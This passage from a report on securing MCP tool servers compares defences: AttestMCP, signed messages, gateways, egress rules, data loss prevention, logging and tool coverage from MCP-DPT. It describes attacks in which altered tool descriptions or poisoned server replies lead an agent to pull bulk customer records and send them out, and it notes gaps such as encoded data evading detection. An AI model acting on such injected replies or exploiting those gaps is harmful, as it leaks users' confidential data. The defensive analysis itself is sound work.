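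Maloyan and Namiot propose AttestMCP, a change to the protocol that would add certificates for what each server may do, signed messages, and user approval before data moves between servers. They report that it cut the rate of attacks across servers to 8.7%. They got the same rate by blocking all data movement between servers, but 31.7% by asking the user. They don't explain how AttestMCP achieves the lower rate when it asks the user by default, so it is unclear how much it would disrupt ordinary work. It adds little delay, with a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message.

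The NSA also recommends signing messages. A signature can reveal that someone altered a reply on its way to the host, but a breached server that still has its signing key can sign false results.

### Gateways and outbound network rules

A gateway is a program that sits between the host and its servers. It can check each caller's identity, reject a token meant for a different server, and apply the same rules to every call. Dhamsania recommends one for any deployment with more than a handful of servers, because developers may otherwise enforce the rules differently.

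A gateway can also keep an approved copy of each tool's description and raise an alert if the description changes. This would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. But *Same Name, Different Server* found that half of the servers with several versions had changed what they advertise, and 370 had moved to a different host address under the same name. Most such changes are probably harmless, so operators may get many alerts that don't matter.

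In the sales example, only the document server's replies changed, not its description, so to catch the breach a gateway would have to inspect those replies or detect that the agent was fetching too many records. Dhamsania writes that Microsoft and the NSA both recommend moving security checks into a layer in front of every server. The NSA is more cautious than this suggests, describing MCP-aware security proxies as limited and still maturing. A gateway that stores tokens for every server is also a valuable target, as Smithery's hosting platform was.

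Outbound network rules control which addresses a server can contact. The NSA advises sending external traffic through a filtering proxy that permits only specified addresses and methods. Shen and colleagues also recommend putting MCP servers in separate network segments with limited access to internal systems. These measures work well against an attacker who uses the server's network position, and they make it harder to send stolen data straight from the server.

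They don't stop data from leaving through a permitted service, which is how the copies sent by postmark-mcp got out. The NSA therefore suggests data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential information in outgoing traffic. The software might spot hundreds of customer records in one message, but could miss them if the agent had summarised or encoded them.

### Shared logs

Logs can help an operator stop a cascade early and work out how far it went. The NSA recommends recording every tool call with its exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result. With the hash, an investigator can check a result even if the operator didn't keep a copy of every reply. For example, if the company has the genuine price list, the investigator can compare its hash with the recorded one to tell whether the document server returned something else.

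The NSA also advises connecting these logs to the organisation's existing security monitoring system. If that system also has the salesperson's request, it could raise an alert when a task about one customer leads to a bulk search and an email to an unfamiliar address.

### Which parts of MCP existing tools protect

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, examined where defences act. They listed 49 types of attack, assigned each to the part of the system best placed to stop it first, and checked which of them 13 security tools could address. The best tool for each part covered:

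| Part of the system | Highest coverage by one tool | Tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 44% | MCIP-Guardian and MCP-Guard |
| Host | 38% | MCP-Gateway |
| Client | 36% | MCP Guardian, MCP Defender and AIM-MCP |
| Server | 50% | MCP Guardian and ToolHive |
| Network connection | 50% | MCP-Gateway |
| Registries and software supply | 100% | ToolHive |

Ten of the 13 tools did not cover the network connection at all. The weak coverage at the host matters more for false results, because only the host receives both the user's request and every server's replies. Rostamzadeh and colleagues place attacks that spread through several tools at the host, and report that at most one of the 13 tools covers them.

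These percentages measure the share of attack types a tool is designed to address, not how many attacks it would stop. They also give every type equal weight. The network connection has only four types of attack, so covering one more raises a tool's score there by 25 percentage points. An operator could combine several tools to cover more types, but two tools with 40% coverage may address the same ones.

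Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that developers have put defences where tools are easiest to inspect, rather than where the defences would have enough information and authority to stop an attack. The sales example supports this. A scan of the document server before installation would not have found the malicious code, which arrived later in an update. The host could have stopped the theft at step 3 by comparing the search with the salesperson's request, but only with a rule for how much data a renewal offer requires.
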